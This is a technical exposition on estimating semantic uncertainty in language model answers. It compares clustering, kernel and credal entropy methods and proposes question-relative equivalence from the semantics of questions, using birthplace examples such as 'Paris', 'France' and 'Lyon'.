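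Suppose a model gives five answers of "Paris", four of "Lyon" and one of "France", which matches both cities. Grouping "France" with "Paris" separates it from four answers it matches, while grouping it with "Lyon" separates it from five, so the method groups it with "Paris". The larger group gains a member that gives no reason to prefer Paris over Lyon. The result is worse when vague answers are common. If eight of ten answers are "France", one is "Paris" and one is "Lyon", a single class violates only the verdict that "Paris" and "Lyon" differ, while moving "Lyon" out would violate the eight verdicts that it matches "France". The method therefore puts all ten together, and the entropy is zero even though the only two answers that named a city disagreed.

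### Spectral clustering

Liu uses spectral clustering, which places answers that share many matches close together and then groups nearby answers. It starts with a matrix E that has a 1 for every pair of matching answers and a 0 for every other pair. A second matrix, D, has each answer's number of matches on its diagonal, and subtracting E from D gives the Laplacian matrix L. For "Paris", "France" and "Lyon", in that order, the rows of L are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1).

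The positions come from the eigenvectors of L, which are the lists of numbers that L only multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. To form K classes, the program takes the K eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Here the first is (1, 1, 1), which doesn't distinguish the answers, and the second is (1, 0, −1), which puts "Paris" at 1, "France" at 0 and "Lyon" at −1. "France" is exactly halfway between the cities, so if the program has to form two classes, it can group "France" with either one.

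The program needs the number of classes, K, before it can start, and this is the larger difficulty. In this example, one class gives an entropy of zero, two give 0.637 and three give 1.099, so the choice of K determines the entropy. Liu suggests choosing K by cross-validation, which hides some of the verdicts and checks which number of classes predicts them best. That is plausible for large collections, but three answers have only three pairs and ten have only 45.

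Liu proves that the estimated entropy converges to the true value as the collection grows, provided that the classes are real and the judge's errors are independent. His simulations used 30, 50 or 70 of his sentences about John's hobbies, with two or three true classes. The true entropies were about 0.7 to 1.1 nats. With four of the six judges, the average error in the estimate was at most 0.08 nats. With the other two, Llama 3.2 and Ministral 3B, it was between 0.13 and 0.49. These two judges' match rates also differed least between pairs with the same meaning and pairs with different meanings. When that difference was below 0.4, the estimated entropy was usually far off. Liu's theory doesn't predict such a sharp change.

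Liu acknowledges that the method doesn't handle texts that partly agree. "Paris" and "France" partly agree, so his proof doesn't cover answers that differ in specificity. Spectral clustering, like correlation clustering, is good at repairing a judge's random mistakes, but a judge isn't making a mistake when it matches "France" with both cities.

### Ten random orders

Bouchard and colleagues tested how much the order of samples affects the greedy algorithm's results on generated code. They used 100 Python problems and 100 SQL database problems, with programs written by Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-4o-mini. For each problem, they shuffled the ten sampled programs ten times and recalculated three scores: the entropy over classes, a score based on the number of classes, and the share of samples that the judge considered equivalent to the original program. This gave 12 settings, one for each combination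 of programming language, model and score.

The next table gives the range of AUROC over the ten runs, followed by the lowest correlation between the scores from any two runs.

| Setting | Entropy | Number of classes | Share equivalent to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.71–0.74; 0.95 | 0.71–0.75; 0.95 | 0.64–0.69; 0.94 |
| SQL, GPT-4o-mini | 0.80–0.83; 0.96 | 0.80–0.83; 0.96 | 0.74–0.80; 0.96 |
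| Python, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.89–0.94; 0.88 | 0.87–0.94; 0.83 | 0.94–0.96; 0.91 |
| Python, GPT-4o-mini | 0.87–0.89; 0.98 | 0.86–0.88; 0.98 | 0.89–0.91; 0.98 |

All the correlations are above 0.82. Bouchard and colleagues report that they exceed 0.94 in 10 of the 12 settings, but their table has only nine at 0.94 or higher. They conclude that the greedy procedure is not sensitive to order.

The last column, the share equivalent to the original, is a useful control because order can't affect a score that involves no clustering. Its variation comes from the judge giving different verdicts on the same pair, and it varies about as much as the other two scores. Most of the variation in the table may therefore be noise from the judge rather than an effect of order on the greedy algorithm. But four of the 12 settings can't count as evidence that order is harmless, because order couldn't have affected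 their results.

The lowest correlations are for Gemini-2.5-Pro on Python, where the model solved 91% of the full problem set. A sample of 100 would contain only about nine failures, so changes on a few problems can noticeably change the AUROC.

The test also seems to have left the most influential answer in place, because the original program always starts the first class and the test reordered only the ten samples. In the birthplace example, with "Paris" as the original answer, the same test would shuffle "France" and "Lyon" and get 0.637 every time. It would show no order effect, even though starting with "France" would have given zero.

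Code is also a favourable case because two programs that give the same outputs for every input are strictly equivalent, and programs don't commonly differ in specificity the way "Paris" and "France" do. The judge was instructed to count programs as equivalent despite "minor variations in edge case handling", but false merges were rare. When the researchers ran the Python programs, all members gave identical outputs in 96% of the classes with more than one member. The relaxed rule would probably be more sensitive to order if it were applied to answers of mixed specificity, which this experiment doesn't test.

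### Large errors on single questions

Scores on individual questions can change completely even when the correlation between two runs is 0.94. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 questions score 0 and the other 500 score 1. If a new order moves 15 questions from 0 to 1 and 15 from 1 to 0, the correlation between the two runs is still 0.94.

Averages are stable because order can't matter on most questions. Ten answers that all match form one class in any order, and ten that all differ form ten classes. Order matters only when an answer such as "France" matches others that don't match each other. Suppose 5% of questions had the five "Paris", four "Lyon" and one "France" described above, and matches were transitive on the rest. A random order would then put "France" first on about one question in 200. Entropy would be falsely zero on those questions, which would lower the average by only about 0.003 nats.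 But a system that withholds answers when entropy is high would let the answers to those questions through as if the model were certain.

A single misplaced answer matters more when samples are small and thresholds are fixed. Min and colleagues draw six answers per prompt and flag a model for review if its entropy is at most 0.3 and most other models disagree with it. Entropy is zero when all six answers are in one class, and the next possible value is 0.451, for a five-to-one split. A threshold of 0.3 therefore requires all six answers to be in the same class. This fits their tests of other thresholds, which flagged 14 cases at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 17 at 0.5, where a five-to-one split first qualifies. If the order in which answers are clustered moves one answer into or out of the main class, the flag can appear or disappear.

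Anyone who uses the greedy algorithm can check whether the score for a particular question depends on the order of the answers. Once the program has compared all the pairs and stored the verdicts, it can repeat the sorting in many orders without running either model again. Ten short answers require at most 45 comparisons. A wide range of entropies across the orders would show that the score depends on the order.

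## Can uncertainty be measured without a single set of classes?

Any clustering of "Paris", "France" and "Lyon" contradicts at least one of the relaxed rule's results, because each answer has to go into exactly one class. A program can avoid this by calculating uncertainty directly from the comparisons. It gives each pair of answers a similarity score from 0 to 1. If "France" scores 0.5 with each city, the two cities score 0 with each other, and every answer scores 1 with itself, then the rows of the similarity matrix Z, in the order "Paris", "France", "Lyon", are (1, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 1). "France" no longer has to be grouped with one city or the other, and the order of the answers doesn't affect the calculated uncertainty.

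### Similarity-sensitive entropy

Ecologists have a similar problem when they measure diversity. A wood with ten species of oak has as many species as a wood with ten unrelated kinds of tree, but most people would call it less diverse. In 2012 Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a family of diversity measures that take the similarity between species into account. One of them gives this form of entropy:

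H = −Σ pᵢ log (Zp)ᵢ, over all answers i

Here pᵢ is the share of samples that give answer i. The term (Zp)ᵢ adds up the shares of all the answers, each multiplied by its similarity to answer i, so it is the average similarity of the samples to answer i.

In the birthplace example, each answer has a share of 1/3. The total for "Paris" is its own share plus half the share of "France", or 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5. The total for "Lyon" is also 0.5. The total for "France" is its own share plus half of each city's, or 0.667. The entropy is (0.693 + 0.405 + 0.693)/3 = 0.597 nats, well below the 1.099 under the strict rule and close to the 0.637 from grouping "France" with one city.

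If every score is 0 or 1 and matching is transitive, (Zp)ᵢ is the probability of answer i's class, and the formula gives semantic entropy. The formula also works when matching isn't transitive. If "France" scores 1 with both cities but the cities score 0 with each other, the result is 0.270.

Graded scores also help with the launch dates. Six answers of "1 October 1998" and four of "1998", with a similarity of 0.5, have an entropy of 0.277. Five answers of "1 October 1998" and five of "3 June 2001" still have an entropy of 0.693, so the formula separates a difference in detail from a contradiction. It can also count a shared year as partial similarity. Ten different days in 1998 have an entropy of 2.303 under both the strict and the relaxed rule, but this falls to 0.598 if any two days in the same year have a similarity of 0.5.

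### Kernel Language Entropy

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known graded measure for language models in *Kernel Language Entropy*. They object that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as from "house".

1. An NLI model labels every pair of answers in both directions. Each "entailment" adds 1 to the pair's score, each "neutral" adds 0.5 and each "contradiction" adds nothing.
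2. The scores become the weights of links in a graph of the answers. Paraphrases have a weight of 2, "Paris" and "France" 1.5, and "Paris" and "Lyon" 0.
3. The program forms the graph's Laplacian, L, as in spectral clustering but with these weights in place of ones and zeros. It then calculates the heat kernel, K = e^(−tL), where t is a setting.
4. It rescales K so that every entry on the diagonal is 1/N for N answers. The diagonal then adds up to 1, which is called unit trace.
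5. It finds the eigenvalues λ of the rescaled matrix and calculates −Σ λ log λ.

The last quantity is the von Neumann entropy, which physicists use for mixtures of quantum states. A kernel here is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. If its trace is 1, the eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can be treated as probabilities.

To compare this with the previous formula, we can skip the graph and use Z/3 as the kernel. Its eigenvalues are 0.569, 0.333 and 0.098, so the three terms are 0.321, 0.366 and 0.227, and the entropy is their sum, 0.914 nats. The same similarity scores give 0.597 with one formula and 0.914 with the other, so a threshold chosen for one can't be reused for the other.

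Semantic entropy is a special case of von Neumann entropy. Suppose nine of ten samples say "Paris" and one says "London". With the Paris answers listed first, the kernel can have 0.1 in every entry of their nine-by-nine block, 0.1 in the last diagonal entry for "London", and zeros elsewhere. Each block has one non-zero eigenvalue, equal to the probability of its class. These eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.33, as before. Nikitin and colleagues prove that a kernel like this exists for any division into classes.

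### How a kernel brings transitivity back

Banning negative eigenvalues imposes a mild form of transitivity. If "France" has similarity s to both cities, the cities' similarity to each other must be at least 2s² − 1. When s is 0.5, this allows a similarity of 0, but the minimum is 0.28 when s is 0.8 and 1 when s is 1. The relaxed rule's verdicts, scored as 1 and 0, therefore can't form a kernel, because they match "France" with both cities but don't match the cities with each other.

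The heat kernel always meets the condition, because it changes the scores. If heat starts at "Paris" and spreads along the links for a time t, K gives the amount that has reached each answer. Some reaches "Lyon" through "France", although "Paris" and "Lyon" are not linked. This table shows the similarities after rescaling, with perfect entailment labels.

| t | "Paris" and "France" | "Paris" and "Lyon" | Entropy (nats) |
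|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.099 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 1.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.06 |

At t = 0, the entropy equals the strict rule's. As t grows, it approaches zero, the value that connected components give. So t controls how far a chain of matches counts as a match, and at t = 1 two answers naming contradictory cities count as half similar. Nikitin and colleagues warn that the entropy collapses towards zero when t is large. They choose t either with labelled questions or by plotting how quickly the entropy falls as they add links to artificial graphs.

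A refusal can have the same effect as "France". Comparing "I don't know" with "Paris" gives "neutral" in both directions, so the link between them has a weight of 1. When one refusal links "Paris" and "Lyon", the similarity between the two cities at t = 1 is 0.30.

A version of the method that needs less computation first sorts the answers into classes and then builds the kernel over the classes. It uses Kuhn and colleagues' greedy clustering, so its result can again depend on the order of the answers.

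### Other graph and neighbour measures

Lin, Trivedi and Sun had already used graphs of answers in 2023. One of their measures sums 1 − λ over every eigenvalue λ below 1 of the graph's normalised Laplacian. When the answers fall into cleanly separate classes, the sum is the number of classes. For the three answers in the matrix Z, the sum is 1.83, or slightly fewer than two classes. Other measures in the same paper use the average similarity between answers, or each answer's distance from the centre of the set.

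Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, drop the graph. For n answers with similarity scores f, they calculate

−(1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(f(i, j)/τ)

The exponential gives most weight to an answer's closest neighbours, and a smaller τ strengthens this effect. They argue that this makes the measure less sensitive to odd answers than a plain average would be. If we set exp(f/τ) equal to Z/n, the formula becomes the similarity-sensitive entropy above for equally weighted samples. The two therefore differ only in how they convert scores into similarities.

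After the conversion, zero no longer means certainty. With the scores in Z and τ = 1, three identical answers give −2.10, the birthplace answers −1.72 and three unrelated answers −1.55, which is still a sensible order.

Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, let an answer belong partly to several groups. They calculate these memberships from the eigenvectors of a graph, build a kernel from the groups, and measure its spread with Rényi entropy. This generalises ordinary entropy by adding a setting for how much rare meanings count. They still have to fix the number of groups in advance. As printed, their formula also depends on the signs of the eigenvectors, which are arbitrary. For example, in a simple graph that links "France" equally to "Paris" and "Lyon", with two groups and a sharpness setting of 1, "Paris"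 belongs 55% to one group and "Lyon" belongs 23% to the same group. Reversing the sign of one eigenvector swaps those figures.

### Which answer was vaguer?

Suppose one model answers "Paris" nine times and "France" once, and another answers "France" nine times and "Paris" once. The first model gives much better evidence to someone who wants to know the city, but similarity-sensitive entropy is 0.106 for both. Any formula that uses only the answers' shares and a symmetric similarity will also give the two models the same score, because swapping the names leaves every number unchanged. Kernel Language Entropy discards the direction of entailment in its first step, when it adds together the labels for the two directions.

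*LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (2024) keeps the direction of entailment by connecting answers with arrows instead of undirected links, so the weight from "Paris" to "France" can differ from the weight from "France" to "Paris". The usual Laplacians need a symmetric matrix, so the method uses a Laplacian based on a random walk, which moves from one answer to another with probability proportional to the weight of the arrow between them.

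If the entailment labels are perfect and every answer has an arrow to itself, this graph distinguishes the two models. But Lin and colleagues' sum of 1 − λ is 1.9 for nine "Paris" and one "France", and 1.1 for one "Paris" and nine "France", so the model that nearly always names the city looks more uncertain. Keeping the direction of entailment is useful only if the score treats vagueness in a way that suits the question.

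*Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) separates two kinds of disagreement. It groups equivalent answers, draws arrows between groups to show implication, and calculates entropy over the graph's roots, usually defined as the groups that no arrow points to. If arrows run from more specific answers to less specific ones, the roots in the birthplace example are "Paris" and "Lyon". Splitting the one-third share for "France" equally between them gives an entropy of 0.693.

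A separate score measures how many of the roots contradict each other. One version divides the number of contradictions, counted in both directions, by the largest number possible. "Paris" and "Lyon" score 1 because they contradict each other, while "an American" and "a playwright" score 0 because they are compatible. Entropy over classes can't distinguish these pairs, since each would have two roots and an entropy of 0.693. The method still needs transitivity for paraphrases because it begins with groups of equivalent answers.

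Another approach scores individual claims instead of whole sets of answers. *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (2024) draws a graph with sampled responses on one side and claims on the other, and links each response to the claims it entails. The simplest score for a claim is the share of responses linked to it. This table shows that score for the two models.

| Ten samples | Support for "born in Paris" | Support for "born in France" |
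|---|---|---|
| Nine "Paris", one "France" | 0.9 | 1 |
| One "Paris", nine "France" | 0.1 | 1 |

This gives the right result for both models without any classes. Claims needn't exclude each other, so their support can add up to more than 1 and doesn't form a probability distribution with an entropy. For a system about to answer "Paris", the support for that claim is probably more useful than an entropy. The paper also tests other measures of how central a claim is in the graph, which account for the other claims that its supporting responses make.

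### What does a similarity of 0.5 mean?

A similarity score of 0.5 can mean that one answer is less specific than the other, or that the judge can't tell whether they mean the same. If two equally common answers really are half similar, their similarity-sensitive entropy is 0.288. If they instead have an even chance of being the same or completely different, the true entropy is either 0 or 0.693, and the average is 0.347. In that case, reporting both possible values would be more honest than reporting 0.288.

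Even with definite labels, a middle score is ambiguous. In Kernel Language Entropy, two answers can get half the maximum weight because they add unrelated details, or because one refuses to answer and the other names a city. They can also get it because of a labelling mistake, with "entailment" in one direction and "contradiction" in the other.

How a method combines the two directions also decides how much a one-way entailment counts. Nikitin and colleagues add the scores, so "Paris" and "France" get three-quarters of the weight of a paraphrase. Li and Du multiply the entailment scores for the two directions. If those scores are 0.95 and 0.10, the product is 0.095, almost the same as for two answers that score a doubtful 0.31 both ways. Multiplying behaves more like the strict rule and adding more like the relaxed rule, so graded scores haven't removed the choice between them. (Li and Du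 also mix in a general measure of similarity, which may soften this effect.)

### Two partitions from several judges

One way to handle doubt about equivalence is to ask several judges and keep their disagreement. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) fine-tunes one model in five ways. Each variant adds a small set of trained weights (a LoRA adapter) to the same fixed model. "Credal" refers to a set of probability distributions used instead of a single one. An answer's lower probability is the smallest that any variant gives it, and its upper probability is the largest.

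Each variant also gets the question and two answers, and gives a probability that the answers are the same. If the lowest of the five probabilities is at least 1/2, the answers are "surely" equivalent. If the highest is at least 1/2, they are "possibly" equivalent. Suppose the variants give "Paris" and "France" probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7, give "Lyon" and "France" the same, and all give "Paris" and "Lyon" a probability below 1/2. The finer partition then puts each answer in its own class. The coarser one follows chains of possible matches and puts all three answers together, even though every variant rated "Paris" and "Lyon" as different.

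Both partitions assume transitivity. The program builds the finer one by taking the answers in order of probability and comparing each only with the most probable member of each class. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes transitivity within a meaning. If all five variants matched "France" with both cities, the number of classes would still depend on which answer came first, as it does with the greedy algorithm, though the order is no longer random.

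The next table compares the partitions on 250 questions per row. A question is "mixed" if at least one class contains both an answer that matches the reference and one that doesn't.

| Model and questions | Finer: classes per question | Finer: mixed | Coarser: classes per question | Coarser: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoQA | 2.98 | 30% | 1.41 | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 3.80 | 60% | 1.01 | 88% |
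| Gemma-2-9B, CoQA | 3.32 | 30% | 1.42 | 64% |
| Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | 2.52 | 38% | 1.00 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CoQA | 6.88 | 19% | 3.94 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 6.62 | 33% | 1.78 | 62% |

On TriviaQA, the coarser partition puts nearly all the answers from Llama and Gemma into one class. Manchingal and colleagues use that partition only to show how unclear the meanings are, and base decisions on the finer one.

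The percentages overstate the errors because the program compared words to decide whether an answer matched the reference. The researchers inspected 40 mixed questions from a separate CoQA set. In 31, the word comparison was wrong. For example, it failed to match "Five" with "5". Seven were real bad merges, all between answers that differed in specificity, such as "a friend of his" and "a man named Stephens". The other two were too long to classify. At that rate, about 7% of all questions in the set would have a bad merge. Requiring five judges to agree therefore doesn't remove the problem of specificity, since all five can apply the same loose standard of sameness.

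That relaxed idea sometimes suits the question. In the paper's worked example, a passage describes the food that families prepare for Diwali, and the question asks what they make for the event. The variants group the answer "special food" with the reference answer, "special holiday meals". Every special holiday meal is special food but not the reverse, yet few readers would want to separate the two answers here.

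### Do graded measures detect errors better?

Nikitin and colleagues tested 12 models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five question sets. Kernel Language Entropy with the heat kernel had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of the 60 pairings of model and question set. With Llama 2 70B Chat, it scored 0.84 on TriviaQA, where semantic entropy scored 0.77, and 0.87 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where semantic entropy scored 0.74. But asking that model whether its own answer was true did almost as well on BioASQ, at 0.86. With Falcon 40B Instruct on Natural Questions, semantic entropy did slightly better than Kernel Language Entropy.

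Newer models gave a different ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini on five question sets, and their neighbour measure had the best average. The heat-kernel version of Kernel Language Entropy did worse than counting the answers in each class. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these kernels may lose information. An unsuitable value of t could also explain the result, since t strongly affects the birthplace example.

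They argue that graded scores matter more as answers get longer. Answers averaged 4.1 words with Llama-3.1-8B and 4.9 with Phi-3-mini, but only 2.3 with the older Llama 2 7B. On one question set, answer length and the number of classes had a rank correlation of 0.83. Once every answer has its own class, counting classes gives the same entropy whatever the answers are, while a graded measure can still separate near-paraphrases from contradictions. Their measure also did best on summaries and translations, where a count of shared words came second among methods that use only the text.

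The credal method's five variants had extra training on similar questions, so the fair baseline is the same five variants with their predictions averaged. The table gives AUROC for detecting Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Five variants, averaged | Credal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.709 | 0.806 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA with a passage | 0.811 | 0.847 | 0.850 |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 0.723 | 0.777 | 0.833 |

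On CoQA, the credal method scored 0.135 higher than semantic entropy, but averaging the variants accounts for 0.097 of that difference. On TriviaQA with a passage, the entropy of the original model's first word-piece also scored 0.850, without any variants or comparison of meanings.

These studies do not produce a single ranking. Liang and colleagues point out that papers use different tests of correctness but compare their results as though the tests were the same. The comparison rule may also matter more than the formula applied to its scores.

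### Deciding whether to answer

Graded scores produce fewer ties than semantic entropy, so a system can choose more freely how many questions to answer, though it still has to make that choice. When Manchingal and colleagues drew 16 answers per question, semantic entropy was zero on most questions, so no threshold could pick out a smaller group as the most certain.

The credal method seems to avoid this choice. It answers only when one meaning's lower probability is above every other meaning's upper probability and at least as large as the total probability the variants gave to answers the search never wrote out. The upper probabilities also include that missing share. On CoQA the method answered 31–48% of questions and was right on 91–96% of those. When the researchers replaced the passage with a wrong one, it answered only 4–8%.

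The credal rule behaves as though a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one earns, although nobody tuned a threshold to make it do so. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses κ points and abstaining earns 0, the cautious policy is to answer when the lower probability is at least κ/(1 + κ). With κ = 1 the threshold is 1/2, and this policy made the same decision as the credal rule on all but 9 of 2,250 questions.

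That trade-off may be wrong for a medical assistant. Llama answered 54% of CoQA questions with 93% accuracy when κ was 0.5, and 16% with no errors when κ was 4. Each judgement of whether two answers are the same also still depends on a cut-off. If one variant's probability that "Paris" and "France" are the same answer moves from 0.51 to 0.49, the finer partition can split them, and their combined probability may no longer be enough for the system to answer.

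## How can the question decide which differences count?

No single cut-off for similarity can suit every question. "Paris" and "France" are interchangeable answers to "In which country was she born?", because anyone who knows where Paris is learns the same country from either. They aren't interchangeable as answers to "In which city was she born?", because only "Paris" names a city. So the question determines whether the difference between the two answers matters. Philosophers and linguists have a theory of what questions mean that explains this and leads to a comparison rule that is always transitive.

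### Questions as partitions

In 1958 the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed that to know what a question means is to know what would count as an answer to it. He later treated the meaning of a question as the set of its possible answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, this account has no clear criterion for a possible answer. Asked who is coming to dinner, someone might reply "Paul is coming", "Only Paul and Nina are coming", "Some girls from my class are coming" or "I don't know". Hamblin's theory counts only the first as an answer, without explaining what is wrong with the others.

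Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, used complete answers instead. They grouped possible worlds, which are all the ways the world might be, into cells. Two worlds belong to the same cell if the complete true answer to the question is the same in both. The cells form a partition, which means that none is empty, no two overlap, and together they cover every world. "Was she born in France?" has two cells. "Which of Ann, Bill and Cara came?" has eight, one for each combination of guests, including nobody.

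One question refines another if each of its cells fits inside a cell of the other. "In which city was she born?" refines "In which country was she born?" if every city lies in a single country, because anyone who learns the city can work out the country. The most fine-grained question is "What is the world like?", which puts every possible world in its own cell.

### Which cells does an answer leave open?

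Suppose the woman could have been born in Paris, Lyon, Berlin or Munich. The city question then has four cells and the country question has two. "Paris" leaves one cell open for either question. "France" leaves one cell open for the country question but two for the city question, because she could have been born in Paris or Lyon.

To put this generally, let Q be the set of cells, A the set of worlds where an answer is true, and J the set of worlds compatible with the background knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is in France. The cells that the answer leaves open are

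Open(A) = {q in Q : some world belongs to q, A and J}

A complete answer leaves one cell open, and a partial answer rules out some cells but leaves more than one. An answer can also be informative without ruling out any cells. For example, "She was born on a Tuesday" rules out no city. *Questioning to resolve decision problems* (van Rooy, 2003) uses the same definition without J, the questioner's information. Groenendijk and Stokhof include J because they think it partly determines what counts as an answer.

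Two answers are equivalent for a question if they leave the same cells open:

A ~ B if and only if Open(A) = Open(B)

This question-relative equivalence is an equivalence relation for any question and any background knowledge, because A ~ B means that Open(A) = Open(B), and equality is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. So if A ~ B and B ~ C, then Open(A) = Open(B) = Open(C), and therefore A ~ C.

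The proof is short because it takes the set for each answer as given, and finding that set is the hard part. It also requires the question, the background knowledge and the reading of each answer to stay fixed, so a judge that switches between reading "Paris" as Paris, Texas, and as Paris, France, can still break transitivity. A program can prevent this by working out each answer's set once, before it compares any answers. Ten answers then need ten judgements instead of as many as 45 comparisons, and their order doesn't affect the result. The program can still get a set wrong. If it places Lyon in Switzerland, it will put "Lyon" in the wrong class for the country question, but it will use the same class whatever the order of the answers.

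### What the rule matches

"Paris, in her aunt's flat" and "Paris, in the middle of a heatwave" both rule out every city except Paris, so they are equivalent answers to the city question. The strict and relaxed rules both treat them as different because neither answer entails the other. "The city with the Eiffel Tower" is also equivalent to "Paris" for anyone who knows where the tower is. Groenendijk and Stokhof discuss cases like this, in which a name and a description are logically independent but equivalent given what the questioner knows.

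"I don't know" and "I have no information about her early life" rule out no birthplaces, so they form one class, separate from every answer that names a place. "Somewhere on Earth" also belongs in this class if everyone already assumed she was born on Earth. The relaxed rule matches that answer with every birthplace, but here it is equivalent to a refusal. "The passage doesn't say where she was born" belongs in this class too, unless the question is "Where does the passage say she was born?" That question has a cell for passages that don't mention her birthplace, so the reply is a complete answer to it.

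The strict rule, mutual entailment, is question-relative equivalence for the question "What is the world like?" Each cell for that question contains a single world, so two answers leave the same cells open only if they are true in exactly the same worlds, given the background knowledge. The strict rule therefore treats every question as if the asker wanted to know everything. Attaching the question to both answers, as Kuhn and colleagues do, doesn't change this, because any difference in truth conditions between the resulting statements still breaks mutual entailment.

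### The birthplace answers

The three sampled answers "Paris", "France" and "Lyon" now have definite classes once the question names a level of detail.

| Answer | Left open for "In which country?" | Left open for "In which city?" |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | France | Paris |
| France | France | Every French city |
| Lyon | France | Lyon |
| Number of classes | 1 | 3 |

For the country question, all three answers are complete and equivalent, so the entropy is zero. For the city question, "Paris" and "Lyon" are complete answers that conflict, while "France" is a partial answer. This gives the same three classes as the strict rule.

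The greedy algorithm with the relaxed rule often produces two classes, with "France" joining whichever city comes first. That result doesn't fit either question, or any other question that both cities settle. If "Paris" leaves one cell open and "France" is equivalent to "Paris", then "France" leaves only that cell open too. Every world where she was born in Lyon is also one where she was born in France, so "Lyon" can't leave any other cell open, and it belongs in the same class.

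Two classes are possible only for a question that at least one of the cities leaves open, such as "Was she born north of the Seine?" The river runs through Paris, so "Paris" and "France" both leave the question open, while "Lyon", well to the south, settles it. But nobody who clusters answers to "Where was she born?" has that question in mind.

The improvement over the relaxed rule is larger for dates. If ten answers give ten different days in 1998, the strict and relaxed rules both put each answer in its own class. For the question "In which year did the service launch?", 1998 is the only year consistent with each answer, so all ten form one class. ChatGPT's three birth dates for Mark Bils, all in 1958, also form one class for a question about the year. The program can find this agreement without another sample that contains just "1958".

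### Conflicting answers and partial answers

Checking only whether two sets are equal doesn't distinguish a missing detail from a contradiction. For the city question, "Paris" is in a different class from both "France" and "Lyon", although it conflicts only with "Lyon". Entropy over these classes therefore counts both differences equally, as entropy under the strict rule does. The sets do contain enough information to tell them apart, and comparing the sets gives four possible relations between answers. The examples in this table are for the city question.

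| Relation | Cells left open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The same cells | "Paris" and "Paris, in her aunt's flat" |
| Refinement | One set is strictly inside the other | "Paris" and "France" |
| Overlap | Some shared, and some found only in each set | "Paris or Lyon" and "a capital city" |
| Exclusion | No cells shared | "Paris" and "Lyon" |

Refinement is transitive, but compatibility isn't. "France" is compatible with each city, but the cities exclude each other. Merging all compatible answers would bring back the problem that question-relative equivalence solves. A program can instead keep the classes as they are and use the other relations to describe how they differ.

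One way to do this is to calculate a range of support for each possible answer. The lower figure is the share of samples that leave only that answer open, and the upper figure is the share that don't rule it out. (Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a general theory of such ranges in the 1960s and 1970s.) Suppose ten samples contain "Paris" five times, "Lyon" four times and "France" once. Support for Paris runs from 0.5 to 0.6 and support for Lyon from 0.4 to 0.5. The ranges are narrow because most samples name a city, though not the same one. If "France" appears nine times and "Paris" once, support for Paris runs from 0.1 to 1, because most samples don't name a city and none rules Paris out. Entropy over classes would be 0.33 in the second case, lower than in the first, although a user who wants the city learns much less.

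### "Where was she born?"

So far the question has named a country or a city. "Where was she born?" names neither, and its wording alone doesn't determine how large the cells should be. Van Rooy recounts an example from the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg, in which Jill is asked whether she knows where she is and replies "Helsinki". Her answer shows that she knows if she is about to step off a plane, but that she doesn't if she is about to step out of a taxi. Ginzburg concluded in 1995 that whether an answer settles a question depends on the goal of the person asking.

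The same applies to birthplaces. "France" is enough for someone compiling a list of Nobel laureates by country. But even "Paris" is a partial answer for someone who wants a copy of the birth certificate, because they need to know which town hall to contact and Paris has several, each for a different part of the city.

The surrounding conversation often reveals a question's purpose. In 1996 the linguist Craige Roberts described conversation as organised around a "question under discussion", which people often break into smaller questions. "Where was she born?" may be a step towards "Which town hall has her records?", and the larger question then determines how finely to distinguish between birthplaces. Most benchmarks give the model a question without this context.

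The same problem arises in programming machines to reason. In a 1985 paper on granularity, Jerry Hobbs observed that a road is a line to someone planning a trip and a surface to someone crossing it. He proposed that a program should choose the properties relevant to its task and treat two things as indistinguishable if they don't differ in any of them. If each relevant property is definitely true or false of everything, this relation is transitive for the same reason that question-relative equivalence is, since two things match exactly when they have the same relevant properties.

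### Do people adjust their answers to the purpose?

In *Goal-driven Answers in the Cards Dialogue Corpus*, Potts (2012) tested whether people do this. He used transcripts of 1,266 online games in which two players searched a maze for playing cards and together had to collect six consecutive cards of one suit. Neither player could see where the other was, so they often asked "Where are you?" The answers ranged from "bottom" to directions that counted squares from a wall.

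Potts labelled the purpose of 599 of these questions on the most common map. In 313 the players were dividing up the maze for a search, in 277 they were trying to meet or to direct each other to a particular card, and in nine the purpose was unclear. To measure how specific a phrase was, he recorded where players were standing whenever they used it, smoothed the results into a probability distribution over the squares, and calculated its entropy in bits. Entropy here measures how vague a phrase is, not how uncertain a model is. "Middle" scored 7.37, "top right" 5.68, and "top right" with a word like "very" or "exactly" added 4.40.

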